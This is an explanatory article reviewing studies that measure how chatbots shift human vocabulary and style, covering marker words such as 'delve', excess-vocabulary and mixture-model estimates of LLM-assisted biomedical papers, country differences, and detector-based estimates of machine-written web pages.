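# Measuring how chatbots change human language and social norms

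## What is being measured, and why it is hard to see

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary prose. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of human text. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. By the spring of 2024, people on social media were remarking that certain words, especially "delve", had become unusually common in research abstracts. Researchers have since studied whether chatbots are changing how whole populations write, speak and treat one another. Their studies measure quite different things, even though they tend to attract similar headlines.

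### Four things that can drift

Vocabulary is the easiest to count. A population-level shift in vocabulary means that a word's frequency across a broad sample of writers or speakers departs from its earlier trend, and that the change comes from many people, not a few prolific ones.

Writing style covers the rest of how a writer puts a text together: sentence length, punctuation, favourite constructions and the order of an argument. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), for example, deals with a construction that language models overuse, in which the writer denies one thing to assert another ("It isn't a delay, it's an opportunity"). If people in general began to write more such sentences, the average rate of use would rise. The differences between writers can also shrink, even if the average stays the same, and researchers call this loss of variety homogenisation.

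Conversational manners are the ways people greet, thank, apologise, praise and disagree. A change in manners counts here only if it appears in how people treat each other, not only in how they talk to machines, since people adapt to machines anyway. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an overview of what language does to human thinking, notes that people already shift their register when they address a voice assistant. Someone who is curt with a voice assistant but as polite to people as before is using two registers, and their manners towards people have not changed.

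A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, which is more than a habit many of them have. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. This habit would become a norm if people came to feel that a friend in distress ought to try the chatbot first, and that ringing someone at midnight was inconsiderate when a machine was available. To show such a shift across a population, researchers would have to ask people repeatedly what they expect and what they disapprove of, starting before chatbots spread. Researchers can count the words in old texts at any time, but they can't recover old expectations unless somebody asked about them at the time. This is a large part of why there is most evidence about vocabulary, arguably the least important of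 the four.

### Pasting a word and picking it up

Even for vocabulary, a rising word count can reflect either tool use or internalisation, and the count alone cannot distinguish them. In tool use, machine-written words enter a text because someone generated or edited it with a chatbot. For example, a biologist gives ChatGPT a rough abstract, asks for better English and submits the result, which now contains the phrase "we delve into the mechanisms". In internalisation, a person uses a chatbot's words or habits unaided after exposure to them. This would be the case if, a year later, the same biologist said "let me delve into that" while answering a podcast question without notes, and would never have said it before she began reading chatbot prose.

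Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, ask much the same question and explain why researchers can no longer answer it from written text. Linguists used to assume that a person had written any text they studied, but for many documents they now have no way of knowing. Conference talks are little better, because the speaker may be reading a script that a chatbot wrote. Anderson and colleagues therefore turned to unscripted podcasts, where they found a moderate rise in marker words, which researchers track because language models use them much more often than people do.

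Whether people paste a chatbot's words or internalise them affects how long those words last. If OpenAI retrains its model and "delve" drops out of the output, it will drop out of the text pasted into journals too. But people who have made the word their own will keep it, and they can pass it on to others who have never used a chatbot. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, people talking with a machine tend to adopt its words, and the tendency is stronger if they think they are dealing with a computer and not a person. This makes internalisation plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, because people may not keep using those words later with others.

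### Counting words

Most studies of vocabulary use one of two measures. Occurrences per million words is a word's count divided by the total number of words in the collection, times a million. Document frequency is the share of documents that contain the word at least once. A podcast guest who says "delve" thirty times in one episode adds thirty occurrences but only one document, so a single speaker distorts document frequency less. However, longer documents are more likely to contain any given word, so comparing document frequency across years requires documents of similar length.

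An invented example shows how the measures work. An archive gains 10,000 abstracts a year, each 200 words long, for a total of 2 million words. In 2022, a certain word occurs 16 times across 14 abstracts, which is 8 occurrences per million words and a document frequency of 0.14%. In 2024, it occurs 60 times across 50 abstracts, which is 30 occurrences per million words and a document frequency of 0.50%, an increase of 0.36 percentage points.

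Chatbots may not account for all of that. Suppose the word was already becoming more common, appearing in 10 abstracts in 2020, 12 in 2021 and 14 in 2022. At two more a year, it would have reached 18 in 2024. That 18 is the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without chatbots. The excess is 50 − 18 = 32 abstracts, or 0.32 percentage points. Studies of excess vocabulary do the same kind of subtraction for many words at once.

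Everything hangs on the 18, which nobody can observe. And the 32 is a mixture of tool use and internalisation in unknown proportions.

### How words spread without chatbots

A straight line is often a poor guide to where a word was heading. Linguists generally expect a successful newcomer to follow an S-curve, which *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (2014) describes as a change that starts slowly, accelerates and ends slowly. *Symmetry and Universality in Language Change* (2015) offers a compact account of why. Let two words compete for one meaning. Word *i* starts at frequency $f_i$ and, with no rival, would grow as $f_i e^{s_i t}$, where $s_i$ is its growth rate and $t$ is time. Because the two shares must add up to one, the newcomer's share is

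$$x_1(t) = \frac{f_1 e^{s_1 t}}{f_1 e^{s_1 t} + f_2 e^{s_2 t}}.$$

If the newcomer starts out rare but grows faster than its rival, this share stays near zero for a while, climbs steeply, then levels off as it approaches one.

*Frequency patterns of semantic change* (2017), a large corpus study of words that acquire new meanings, adds a latency phase before the climb. This makes counterfactuals harder to estimate, because a word that was almost flat until 2022 and rose sharply in 2023 might simply have reached the end of its latency phase. If the word in the invented example was at the start of an S-curve, its natural level in 2024 was higher than 18 and the excess was smaller than 32. This explanation is hard to rule out for a single word, but it is far less plausible for dozens of words with no shared meaning that all start rising at the same time, which is a good reason to track lists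 of marker words instead of just one.

Events, by contrast, cause sudden spikes in word use. "Omicron" became much more common in medical abstracts when the Covid variant appeared, and "Türkiye" spread after the country asked others to use that spelling. Authorities can also change usage by decree, as when the German spelling reform of 1996 replaced "ß" with "ss" in many words. A rapid rise alone therefore does not identify a chatbot effect. "Delve" and "intricate" are unusual because they became more common quickly without naming anything new.

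### Why models have a vocabulary of their own

Marker words are useful only if researchers can tie them to the models without relying on the rise they want to explain. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) did this for biomedical English. They began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, and compared each word's occurrences per million in 2020 with those in the first months of 2024. About 7,300 words had risen significantly. They went through the words with the steepest increases by hand and removed those with an evident cause, such as "omicron" and "metaverse", until they had fifty words whose rise had no evident cause.

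Juzek and Ward then took 10,000 human-written abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one and write a new abstract from the summary. Each machine abstract covered the same study as a human one, so differences in subject could not explain differences in wording. Of the fifty words whose rise was unexplained, ChatGPT used 21 significantly more often than the human authors had. Over the four years, "delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million, "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19 and "intricate" from 6.22 to 44.22.

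The comparison with abstracts written by ChatGPT kept one of the fifty words, "mash", from being mistaken for a chatbot word. Its use had risen tenfold, but ChatGPT does not overuse it. The most likely cause is that liver specialists renamed a disease in 2023 and its new abbreviation is MASH. The two annotators evidently missed this change.

It is also unclear why a model uses these words so often. Its training data does not seem to explain it, since ChatGPT used the 21 words far more often than they occur in scientific preprints, news text or Wikipedia, though OpenAI has not disclosed the actual training data. A popular theory held that "delve" came from the English of Nigeria or other countries where companies hire people to rate chatbot answers. Juzek and Ward found no support for this theory in a corpus of regional Englishes, but most of the regional samples contain only about a million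 words, too few to show much about such a rare word.

Juzek and Ward's preferred explanation for the overused words is learning from human feedback. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer pays people to compare alternative answers and then adjusts the model towards the ones they favour. If hurried raters take words like "intricate" as a sign of quality, the model will learn to use them. Juzek and Ward first looked for indirect evidence by comparing the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version, which has been through fine-tuning and human feedback. They measured how predictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were to each version. With the base version, the scores were almost the same (1.616 for human text and 1.633 for ChatGPT's, where lower means more predictable). With the chat version, ChatGPT's text was more predictable (0.886 against 1.051). Whatever makes text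 sound like ChatGPT therefore seems to arrive late in training, though whole abstracts differ in much more than the 21 overused words. Juzek and Ward then asked 201 participants in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. The participants showed no significant preference overall, and they tended to reject abstracts that opened with "delve". Juzek and Ward called the experiment inconclusive and suspected that some participants already associated "delve" with AI.

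Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a newer Llama. They had both versions of the model continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts. Of 32 overused words listed in earlier papers, 28 were more common in the tuned version's output. The headline percentages are less reliable. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but from 0.6 per million words in a corpus of 2.3 million, which is one or two occurrences.

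To test the human side of the hypothesis, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that rates chatbot answers. Participants read pairs of abstracts on the same topic, one with many of the words that tuning promotes and one with few. The pairs excluded well-known examples such as "delve". About half of the possible ratings passed the attention checks, and in those, participants preferred the version with more of the promoted words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, and they had predicted a slight bias, since training could amplify it. But their test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, when they came from a couple of hundred people judging the same thirty pairs. They add a regression to deal with this, but it compares the preference with zero when it should compare it with an even split. Their figures imply a standard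 error of about 0.016, which puts 0.524 only one and a half standard errors above 0.5, a difference that chance could produce.

So there is good evidence that the overuse enters after the basic training, but only thin evidence that raters' taste in words causes it. The tuned Llama also had instruction and safety training, which Juzek and Ward consider unlikely causes but did not test separately. The hypothesis has nonetheless become the standard account. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, from September 2026, names this stage of training as the apparent source and relies on the same two papers. *Artificial Epanorthosis* extends the idea from words to whole constructions, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

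Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, which complicates the idea that models are pushing an alien vocabulary on people. Juzek and Ward point out that raters tend to be young, and suggest that the models may be speeding up an ordinary change between generations. In that case, chatbots and generational change would both contribute to the rise, and the useful question would be how much sooner the words became common because of chatbots.

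### How many people are exposed

Whatever the mechanism, it could affect many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) says the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, and Rocha's *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure for ChatGPT specifically. The number of distinct people is probably somewhat lower because, by OpenAI's own account, people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*).

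Surveys avoid that problem. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* gives the share of US adults who use it, by age:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

Pew Research Center changed the wording of its question in 2026, so its result from that year is not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Its *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 24% of U.S. adults use a chatbot of any brand every day and 51% don't use chatbots at all.

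That 51% is not an unexposed comparison group. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least some people who never open a chatbot regularly read machine-written text, and everyone gets emails from people who do use one. The age gradient isn't a clean test either. If chatbots were changing speech, young people should change first, but linguists also expect young people to lead ordinary language change.

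## Marker words in biomedical papers

Researchers have no unexposed population for comparison, so they have mostly compared writers with their own past. Biomedicine suits this approach because PubMed adds more than a million abstracts a year and keeps the old ones, so even a fairly rare word has a long, steady record of use.

### Excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from epidemiology to words. Statisticians estimated the Covid pandemic's death toll by subtracting the number of deaths expected in an ordinary year from the actual number. Kobak's team did the same with word frequencies. Using 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they calculated the share of abstracts containing each word in each year. Their main analysis covers the 26,657 words that appeared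 in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024.

They projected each word's 2024 frequency from 2021 and 2022, and skipped 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it. If $q$ is the observed frequency and $p_{\text{human}}$ the projected one, then

$$p_{\text{human}}(2024) = q(2022) + 2\max\{q(2022) - q(2021),\ 0\}.$$

The projection extends the last yearly change before ChatGPT for two more years, but keeps a declining word at its 2022 level. For the invented word in the previous section, this gives 18 abstracts (14 + 2 × 2).

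Two measures then compare a word's observed frequency with its projected frequency: the gap, $q - p_{\text{human}}$, and the ratio, $q / p_{\text{human}}$. The ratio is good at finding rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as projected but still appears in very few abstracts. Common words are easier to find with the gap. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than projected, an increase that would be barely noticeable as a ratio. A word counts as excess vocabulary if its gap is above one percentage point or its ratio is unusually high for a word of its frequency.

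The same calculation for earlier years serves as a rough placebo test. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one point. Even "Zika", which reached 40 times its projected frequency in 2017, stayed below that. Covid then produced as many as 190 excess words in a year, in 2021, compared with 454 in 2024. These totals count forms such as "delve" and "delves" separately. Merging them leaves 180 words in 2021 and 343 in 2024.

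The two peaks consist of different kinds of words. Kobak and colleagues sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably". They worked from an alphabetical list without seeing the years, so their expectations about 2024 couldn't bias the labels. Nearly all the Covid words were content words ("respiratory", "remdesivir"), and most content words were nouns. Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. Like "delve", these style words don't refer to anything new, so no event or discovery readily explains their rise.

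The team reasoned that if the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and chatbots caused the increase, then chatbots were used on at least 5.2% of abstracts. Pooling words raises this minimum, with an abstract counted once if it contains any word in the set. A set of 291 rarer style words had a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", had a gap of 13.4. Averaging the two gives the published estimate that chatbots processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year. The agreement between the two sets is only moderately reassuring, because the words in both were chosen for having risen in 2024 and come from the same abstracts.

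The smaller figure of 10% comes from the preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), by Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues. Its data ended in June 2024, and in that data both sets of words had gaps of about 11 points. By comparison, a set of four Covid words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021, about half the 2024 gap for chatbot words.

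### From a gap to a share of papers

The excess frequency of marker words understates chatbot use because some chatbot-assisted abstracts contain none of these words, and others contain one that the author would have used anyway. Neither group adds to the excess. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found a way to correct for much of this in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*.

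Let $\beta$ be the share of papers written with some help from a chatbot. Let $p_{\text{human}}$ be the share of unaided papers that contain a given word, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ the share of assisted papers that do. The share observed in the whole collection is then a weighted average:

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}} + \beta\,p_{\text{LLM}}.$$

Subtracting $p_{\text{human}}$ from both sides gives $q - p_{\text{human}} = \beta\,(p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}})$, and so

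$$\beta = \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}}.$$

Researchers can count $q$ and project $p_{\text{human}}$ from earlier years. They can't observe $p_{\text{LLM}}$, because nobody knows which papers had help. But it is a share, so it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 makes the denominator as large as it could possibly be and the result as small as it could possibly be:

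$$\beta \;\ge\; \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{1 - p_{\text{human}}}.$$

This bound is never lower than the old gap, because dividing the gap by a number below 1 can only raise it. The improvement is larger for words that are more common in human writing.

For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in the collection in December 2025, against a projected 33%. The gap is 17 points, so the new lower bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. The true share of assisted abstracts may still be much higher. If 60% of them contained "these", it would be 0.17/(0.60 − 0.33), or 63%.

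Under the projection, 67% of abstracts would not contain "these", but only 50% lacked it, so a quarter of the expected abstracts without the word are missing. If chatbots always used the word, every missing abstract would be one that a chatbot had altered, and the bound would be exact.

No single word is that reliable, but a set of words can come close. Suppose that half of all abstracts are assisted, and that twenty words each appear independently in 5% of unaided abstracts and 15% of assisted ones. One word gives a bound of 0.05/0.95, about 5%. But 64% of unaided abstracts and 96% of assisted ones contain at least one of the twenty, so the observed share is 80% and the bound rises to roughly 45%, close to the true 50%. The plain gap for the full set is 16 points.

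A set can also be too large. If nearly every human paper already contains one of the words, $1 - p_{\text{human}}$ is close to zero, and a small error in the projection causes a large error in the bound. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore ranked the 379 style words from the earlier study by frequency and tried 19 cut-offs, each time pooling all the words rarer than the cut-off. They discarded any set whose bound had a standard error above 2.5 points and kept the highest remaining bound. Including common words raised the bound. The set of the 200 rarest words gave only 11% for December 2025, less than the word "these" gave alone. Almost every paper usually contained a word from the best set, which implies that $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is close to 1, so the team treat the highest bound as an estimate of $\beta$.

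With this correction, the estimate for 2024 abstracts is 31%, compared with a gap of 13.5 points in the earlier study, though the two collections of papers differ somewhat. Several other published figures are also gaps, and probably too low for the same reason. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of papers from all disciplines in the Dimensions database. To allow generously for ordinary change, Gray assumed that use of a group of words would grow for two years at its fastest yearly rate between 2017 and 2022. Even so, about 731,000 more papers than projected contained at least two of eight marker words in 2024, or 12.2% of the year's output. As a placebo test, Gray ran the same analysis on "red", "blue" and "yellow". The surplus was 0.6% for papers with any one colour and slightly below zero for papers with two. This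 rules out a change in the database's coverage as the main cause. The test is a weaker check on the projection, because colour words don't go in and out of academic fashion as "crucial" might.

*Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (Sanger and Maurer, 2026) adapted the excess-word method to engineering abstracts and estimated 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. The pooled figures subtract the 2022 share without projecting it forward, so they include any growth in that share that would have happened without chatbots.

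### Which parts of a paper

Holzwarth and colleagues applied their estimator to 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central, an archive of open-access full texts. The papers date from 2017 to 2025, and all have an Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion. For each set of words, the team fitted a straight line to the years 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025.

| Part of the paper | Median length in words | Estimate, 2024 | Estimate, December 2025 | Estimate for 255-word extracts, December 2025 |
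|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 31% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 595 | 34% | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 1,852 | 30% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 43% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper without abstract | 5,156 | 52% | 89% | 40% |

The headline figure of 89% means that papers free of every word in the chosen set had fallen to about a ninth of their projected number. One chatbot-polished paragraph is enough to put a paper in the count, so the figure is not the share of text that chatbots wrote. For a random 255-word passage, the estimate is 40%. The 89% also describes writing from some time before December 2025, since Gray reckons that authors may write a journal article six to twelve months before it appears.

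The equal-length extracts are meant to make the sections comparable, since a longer section gives an author more chances to use a chatbot and marker words more chances to appear. On these extracts, the figure is 68% for the Discussion and 32% for the Methods, which the paper's abstract describes as chatbots being twice as likely to help with a Discussion paragraph as with a Methods paragraph.

Authors probably do use chatbots less for Methods, but part of the factor of two could come from the word list. The 379 marker words come from a study of abstracts, where authors promote their findings. Words like "crucial" and "insights" also suit a Discussion, but they are less likely to appear in a sentence about centrifuge speeds. If chatbots edit Methods sections without adding many of these words, $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is well below 1 there and the estimate is too low.

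### Estimating with samples of machine text

An older approach tries to measure $p_{\text{LLM}}$ instead of replacing it with 1. Researchers have a chatbot produce sample text, count how often each word appears in it, and work out which mixture of human and machine text best fits the published papers.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, did this with 1.12 million preprints and journal articles. For their machine text, they had a model reduce human paragraphs to outlines and then write full paragraphs from the outlines. They used the word frequencies in both kinds of text to calculate how probable each published sentence $x_i$ would be if a human had written it, $P(x_i)$, and if a machine had, $Q(x_i)$. Their estimate is the machine share $\alpha$ that maximises

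$$\sum_i \log\big[(1-\alpha)\,P(x_i) + \alpha\,Q(x_i)\big].$$

A sentence containing "pivotal" and "showcasing" is more probable under $Q$, so a collection with many such sentences gets a higher $\alpha$. When the team mixed known proportions of machine text, up to 25%, into papers from 2022, the estimates of $\alpha$ were off by at most 3.5 percentage points.

By September 2024, chatbots had heavily altered an estimated 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts, compared with 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in a group of *Nature* journals. The estimate for computer science was already 2.4% in November 2022, before ChatGPT could have contributed, so about two points of the later figure are probably false positives. When the team had a chatbot only proofread some abstracts, the estimate rose by about one point. A paper whose author asked ChatGPT to fix the grammar would therefore add little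 to these estimates, but it could easily count towards the 89%.

The method's accuracy depends on its sample of machine text. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, also fitted a mixture to computer-science abstracts, but made their machine text by giving GPT-3.5 real abstracts with the instruction "revise the following sentences". Their estimate for early 2024 was about 35%, while an earlier version of the study by Liang and colleagues gave 18% for much the same abstracts at about the same time.

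The formula for $\beta$ suggests why. A model that revises an existing abstract keeps many of the author's words, so its output is closer to human writing than a paragraph it writes from an outline. The closer $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is to $p_{\text{human}}$, the smaller the denominator, and the more assisted papers it takes to explain the same rise in marker words. Nobody knows which sample is closer to what scientists do, and the wording of the prompt also matters. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compares GPT's revisions of the same abstracts under different prompts. Most revisions had fewer sentences than the original, but a prompt that combined all the instructions produced more and longer sentences. Part of the difference between 18% and 35% may also come from the units, since one team's figure refers to sentences and the other's to whole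 abstracts.

Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator avoids the problem because it needs no sample, which is its main attraction. The mixture models are still a useful check on it. Liang and colleagues found less machine text in the methods and experiments sections of computer-science papers than in abstracts and introductions. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the same model to two million biomedical papers and found substantially less machine text in Methods and Results than in Introductions and Discussions. The difference between sections therefore doesn't depend on the list of 379 words, though its exact size might.

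### Differences between countries

Chatbot use seems to vary widely with where authors work. When Holzwarth and colleagues sorted papers by the first author's country, their estimates for 2025 were 85% for South Korea, 82% for China and 80% for Taiwan, but 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined figure was 37% for seven countries they class as mainly native English-speaking, compared with 72% for the rest of the world. (The seven include South Africa, where most people speak another language at home.) Kobak and colleagues found the same ordering in the 2024 abstracts, with gaps of about 20 points for the three Asian countries and 5 for the United Kingdom and Australia.

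One explanation is that chatbots help most where writing in English is hardest. The earlier study also suggests that native speakers may use chatbots just as often but be better at noticing and deleting words that sound wrong, such as "pivotal". An author who deletes all of these words isn't counted as a chatbot user.

The estimate for English-speaking countries is also sensitive to small errors in the projection. In 2022, 92% of their papers already contained at least one of the marker words used for this comparison, so a change could show only in the other 8%. By 2025 that share had fallen to 4%. The estimate of 37% implies a projection that a little over 6% of papers would have no marker words in 2025. The estimate would have been 20% if the right projection were 5%, and 50% if the share had stayed at 8%. In the rest of the world, 21% of papers had no marker words in 2022, so an error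 of a point or two in the projection would affect the estimate of 72% much less.

Liu and colleagues found a much smaller difference. Their estimated share of machine-written sentences rose from 5.7% before ChatGPT to 17.1% in 2024 in English-speaking countries, and from 3.8% to 19.3% elsewhere. The difference may be smaller because they measured sentences rather than papers and used a much looser definition of an English-speaking country, requiring only that a fifth of its people speak the language. Their data on English proficiency are stronger evidence than this two-way split. Machine-written text tended to increase more in countries with lower proficiency, with a rank correlation of −0.65. The increase was 3.5 percentage points in the Netherlands, which ranks first for proficiency, and 10.2 in China, which ranks 91st. The direction of the difference is therefore well established, but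 I would not put much weight on a ratio of two to one.

The same data show the two groups of countries converging. In 2022, 92% of papers from the English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from the others contained at least one of the marker words. In 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. Some of this is a ceiling effect, because no share can pass 100%. But the shares of papers without any marker words also converged, falling from 8% to 4% in the English-speaking countries and from 21% to 5% in the others. The convergence in these words is therefore real, though whether a 5,000-word paper contains any of 251 words is a crude measure of how alike two papers sound.

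### How wrong could the estimate be?

The estimates by Holzwarth and colleagues all depend on a straight line fitted to 2018 to 2022 and extended for up to three years. The team accept that this projection becomes more doubtful each year. Their country data can be used to calculate how much an error would matter. Across all countries, 83% of papers contained a marker word in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, and the estimate of chatbot use was 68%. Those rounded figures imply a projection that about 84% of papers would have contained a marker word in 2025 without chatbots. If the true figure were 88%, the estimate would fall to 58%. It would fall to 50% if the true figure were 90%, but that would require a rise of seven points in three years, compared with about one point in the projection.

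The use of individual words sometimes accelerates, as the S-curve predicts, but a jump like that across a whole vocabulary would be unprecedented in these archives. Sanger and Maurer fitted their trend line to a longer period, 2010 to 2022, and checked every year from 2005. The 32 largest gaps from the trend line were all in 2024 and 2025.

The choice of word set is another possible source of error. If the projection happens to be too low for one set, the bound for that set will be too high, and because the method takes the highest of several bounds, that set is the most likely to be chosen. To check for this problem, the team generated 100,000 artificial texts with 500 marker words, fixed the true share of assisted texts, and ran their procedure. It recovered the true share to within two percentage points at every level from 0 to 100%.

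The simulation shows that chance variation in word counts causes little error in the estimates. It doesn't test the projection, because it took the human word frequencies directly from the artificial "before" texts, which had no trend to project. It also drew each word independently, whereas real authors have habits. A terse writer may avoid most of these words even after a chatbot has edited the draft, which would make the real estimates too low.

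Surveys provide a loose outside check. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 used language models for help with writing, close to their estimate of 77% of papers for all of 2025. But the survey counts people rather than papers, and a paper with six authors counts as using a language model even if only one of them did.

The hardest problem is that the method assumes all the excess comes from chatbot use. Its equation allows only two kinds of paper, those written with chatbot help and those by people who write as the trend from before ChatGPT predicts. The method therefore counts a scientist as a chatbot user even if she writes "crucial" unaided because she has read so much chatbot prose. Kobak and colleagues say they can't separate such internalisation from direct use, but they expect it to be much smaller and slower. Some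 authors also now avoid notorious words such as "delve", which lowers the estimate.

Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked twelve marker terms in 2.4 million full texts and found that the terms increasingly appear together. The correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" across papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. This is indirect evidence of chatbot use, since a chatbot tends to use many of its typical words in the same text, while people who pick up the words one at a time should be less likely to use them together. It isn't conclusive, because someone could pick up the whole style at once, and Kousha and Thelwall decline to choose between the explanations.

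A little algebra shows how much internalisation would matter. Take the unaided papers that would once have contained no marker words, and let $a$ be the share of them that now contain one because the author picked it up from chatbots. A single "crucial" in 5,000 words is enough. If assisted papers always contain a marker word, the estimator returns

$$1 - (1-\beta)(1-a)$$

instead of $\beta$. With no chatbot use at all, it would return $a$ and report every convert as a user. At the level of December 2025, however, the effect is modest. If $a$ were 20%, the true share of assisted papers would be 86% instead of 89%, and if $a$ were 50%, it would be 78%. The finding that most biomedical papers had some help from a chatbot therefore survives a good deal of internalisation. For the same reason, the method is almost useless for detecting internalisation: half of these unaided authors could have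 taken up the vocabulary, and the estimate would be only eleven points too high.

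## Machine-written text on the open web

Few people read biomedical abstracts, so the figures for journals are a poor measure of how much machine-written text the public sees. The open web is a better guide, but its pages range from recipes to court notices and the mix keeps changing, so projecting word frequencies from earlier years is risky. Most studies of the web therefore use an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote or edited a text.

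Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked 490,000 English-language web pages for AI-written text in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study. They drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web about once a month.

The Pew team used Open Pangram, a small, freely available detector related to a commercial product. Its developer, Pangram, trained it on 60,000 texts written by people, by chatbots, or by people with a chatbot's edits. It scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written), and the team flagged every page that scored 0.2 or more. Using a chatbot to correct mistakes hardly raises the score, so a flagged page usually involved heavier chatbot use than a biomedical paper needed to be counted.

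### One page in ten, or one in three

*One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (The National, 2026) reports that the detector flagged 9.6% of all pages in the July 2026 snapshot and 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The first figure is lower because the snapshot includes everything online at the time, and much of that is older than ChatGPT.

The 35% leaves out undated pages as well as old ones. Pew Research Center explains in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the 35% comes from at most 1,500 of the 10,000 pages. If those pages were typical, and the detector flagged 1% of older pages, then an overall rate of 9.6% would mean that only about a quarter of the web is newer than ChatGPT. If the real proportion is higher, the detector must flag undated new pages less often than dated ones. That would not be surprising,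 since news sites and blogs usually date their pages and a plumber's home page usually doesn't have a date.

Other studies measure the machine-written share of different sets of pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked at pages when the Internet Archive first saved them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only articles and counts those that are mainly machine-written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

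| Study | Pages counted | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Longer pages in English only, August 2026 | 33% |
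| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The two figures of 35% cover different periods, though Pew Research Center treats them as broadly in line. One covers everything published over three and a half years, and the other covers only what was new in mid-2025. When the machine-written share of new pages is rising, the figure for the whole period should be lower than the figure for new pages at any given date, so the match is partly a coincidence.

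The gap between 10% and 33% is harder to explain, because both teams used Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues calculate that if they counted short pages and skipped their text extraction, the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range, so some of the difference is still unexplained.

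Pew's figures also vary greatly by domain. Each percentage below is a six-month average.

| Domain | Flagged, early 2021 | Flagged, early 2024 | Flagged, early 2026 | Pages sampled, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 3.76% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 2.00% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.70% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.41% | 1.42% | 0.76% | 669 |

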